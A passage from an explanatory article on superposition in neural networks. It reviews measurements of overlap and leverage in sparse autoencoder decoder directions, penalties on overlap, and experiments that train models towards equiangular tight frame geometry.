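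An autoencoder with 16 directions per dimension, trained on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, had the highest ratio, 1.2018. The same number of random directions would cause that much interference in about 3,440 dimensions instead of 4,096. At the model's last layer, the ratio was 1.0178. The number of directions affected the ratio much less than the layer did. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the ratio was 1.067 with about 5 directions per dimension and 1.073 with 85.

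The last row of the table is from a test of whether fitting an autoencoder is enough to produce uneven leverage. The research group EleutherAI had trained autoencoders in the same way on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. The autoencoder for the trained model had the higher ratio in all ten layers, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned. The ratios for the random copy are also above those of random directions, so fitting the autoencoder seems to account for a small part of it. Borobia and colleagues know of no other such pair of models.

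Even so, an autoencoder's directions may differ from the model's. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an example in which the autoencoder itself creates overlap. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal directions, and every text about dogs activates both with strength 1. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the activation strengths, an autoencoder that represents the two separately has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. With one direction for the combination, it reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, and it can keep the "animal" direction for other animals only. The two learned directions then have a cosine of 0.71, although the model's are orthogonal.

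A model with random weights may have far fewer features that are nested in this way, so the comparison with the random copy can't rule out that the autoencoder produces much of the uneven leverage in response to such features. Borobia and colleagues also didn't exclude directions that never become active, which change R without affecting what an autoencoder computes.

Since the first version of the paper, titled *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery for Computation in Superposition*, Borobia and colleagues have corrected three formal statements, withdrawn two experimental findings and added the measurements of released matrices.

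### Does being closer to the bound help?

Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks, for which they could choose the loss. With twice as many features as dimensions, networks that minimised the fourth power of the error came extremely close to the bound. The table compares them with random directions. The worst-case limit is the number of active features at which a linear readout with a threshold first fails for some feature. It can be fractional because it comes from an optimisation problem.

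| Dimensions | R, trained | R, random | Limit, trained | Limit, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

In 200 dimensions, the two arrangements differ by less than half a percent in R but by 29% in the worst-case limit. Average interference can hardly explain the 29% difference. Training seems to have removed unfavourable combinations of overlaps that barely affect the average. The advantage of training shrinks with width, from 42% in 50 dimensions to 18% in 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for the same number of steps, so the widest may simply have needed more steps.

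A large R can still indicate a problem. Networks trained with ordinary squared error had R values between 18.6 and 32.3, and at least one feature in each became unreadable as soon as two features were active. Their feature vectors had very unequal lengths, and the longer ones easily obscured the short ones. Normalising the vectors, as in the measurements of released matrices, would hide this problem.

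The worst-case guarantee for released autoencoders fails at 4 to 40 fewer active features than the guarantee for random directions. Borobia and colleagues point out that this figure and R both depend on the same leverages, so they aren't independent evidence. We can't tell from either whether an autoencoder is better at explaining or steering a model. Shi and colleagues stress that bounds on the linear reconstruction of features don't bound the loss on a network's task.

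### Penalties on overlap in autoencoders

Several methods directly push autoencoders towards low overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared inner products between decoder directions, so that editing one feature disturbs others less. For unit vectors, this penalty is the frame potential, apart from constants, so any tight frame minimises it. With 16 directions per dimension, random directions are within 7% of the minimum. Such a penalty can separate unusually close pairs, but it does not favour an ETF over other tight frames.

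*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises the inner product between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder vector, to avoid having several features for the same concept, such as "dog". The bound for separate readouts applies here, so the penalty can't reach zero if there are more features than dimensions and each readout has full strength. The penalty still greatly reduced the number of features the autoencoder never used.

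A different definition of overlap can make directions look more orthogonal than they are. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the ordinary inner product ⟨u, v⟩ with u^T (WW^T)⁻¹ v, where W contains the decoder directions, and reports that the directions are approximately orthogonal in this sense. But if all leverages are equal, the mean squared overlap after normalisation is exactly (n−d)/(d(n−1)), whatever the ordinary angles are, so random directions would pass the same test. More informatively, the trained encoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B matched the decoder directions multiplied by a matrix of this kind, which is the form of the best linear readout.

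Low overlap can still be useful for comparing autoencoders trained on the same data. Researchers have to choose how many features an autoencoder may use per input. In toy data with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that the average absolute cosine between decoder directions is lowest when this number is correct. When it is too high or too low, the autoencoder mixes several features into one direction, and these mixed directions overlap more.

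Even so, the lowest possible overlap isn't necessarily the right target for a language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared decoder directions with written explanations of the features they represent, and found that features with more similar directions also had more similar explanations (rank correlation 0.42). A penalty strong enough to remove all such overlap would also remove some of the information about which features are similar in meaning.

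Standard scores may be similar whether an autoencoder's directions are learned or nearly random. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. On several evaluations, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones.

### Training a language model towards an ETF

The most direct test on a language model comes from Kim's 2026 workshop paper, *The Ψ Paradox in Extreme Superposition*. Kim used a score, Ψ, that equals 1 for an ideal ETF-like arrangement of the embeddings, and adjusted the strength of regularisation during training according to Ψ. The model's predictions on new text improved and Ψ rose, but Ψ stayed far from 1.

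Kim got most of the same improvement with a much simpler method, scaling the embedding vectors to length 1 without any term that rewarded a higher Ψ. Because Ψ rose here too, a correlation between Ψ and performance could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of ETF geometry. Kim suggests that the gains come mainly from making the vector lengths more equal.

Liu and colleagues suggest that nGPT, a transformer that keeps its activations and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, may perform well because it encourages superposition. Kim's result is compatible with a simpler explanation, that giving vectors equal lengths helps whatever the angles between them. The experiments used small MiniGPT models and TinyShakespeare, a text of about a million characters, so they can't show what would happen in a large model.

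Wu and Papyan found in *Linguistic Collapse* that evenly spread class means correlate with lower loss, but this correlation leaves the same question open. Reducing interference by other means may well help. Borobia and colleagues cite *Expand neurons, not parameters* (2025), by Linghao Kong and others, in which networks with the same number of parameters performed better when their features interfered less.
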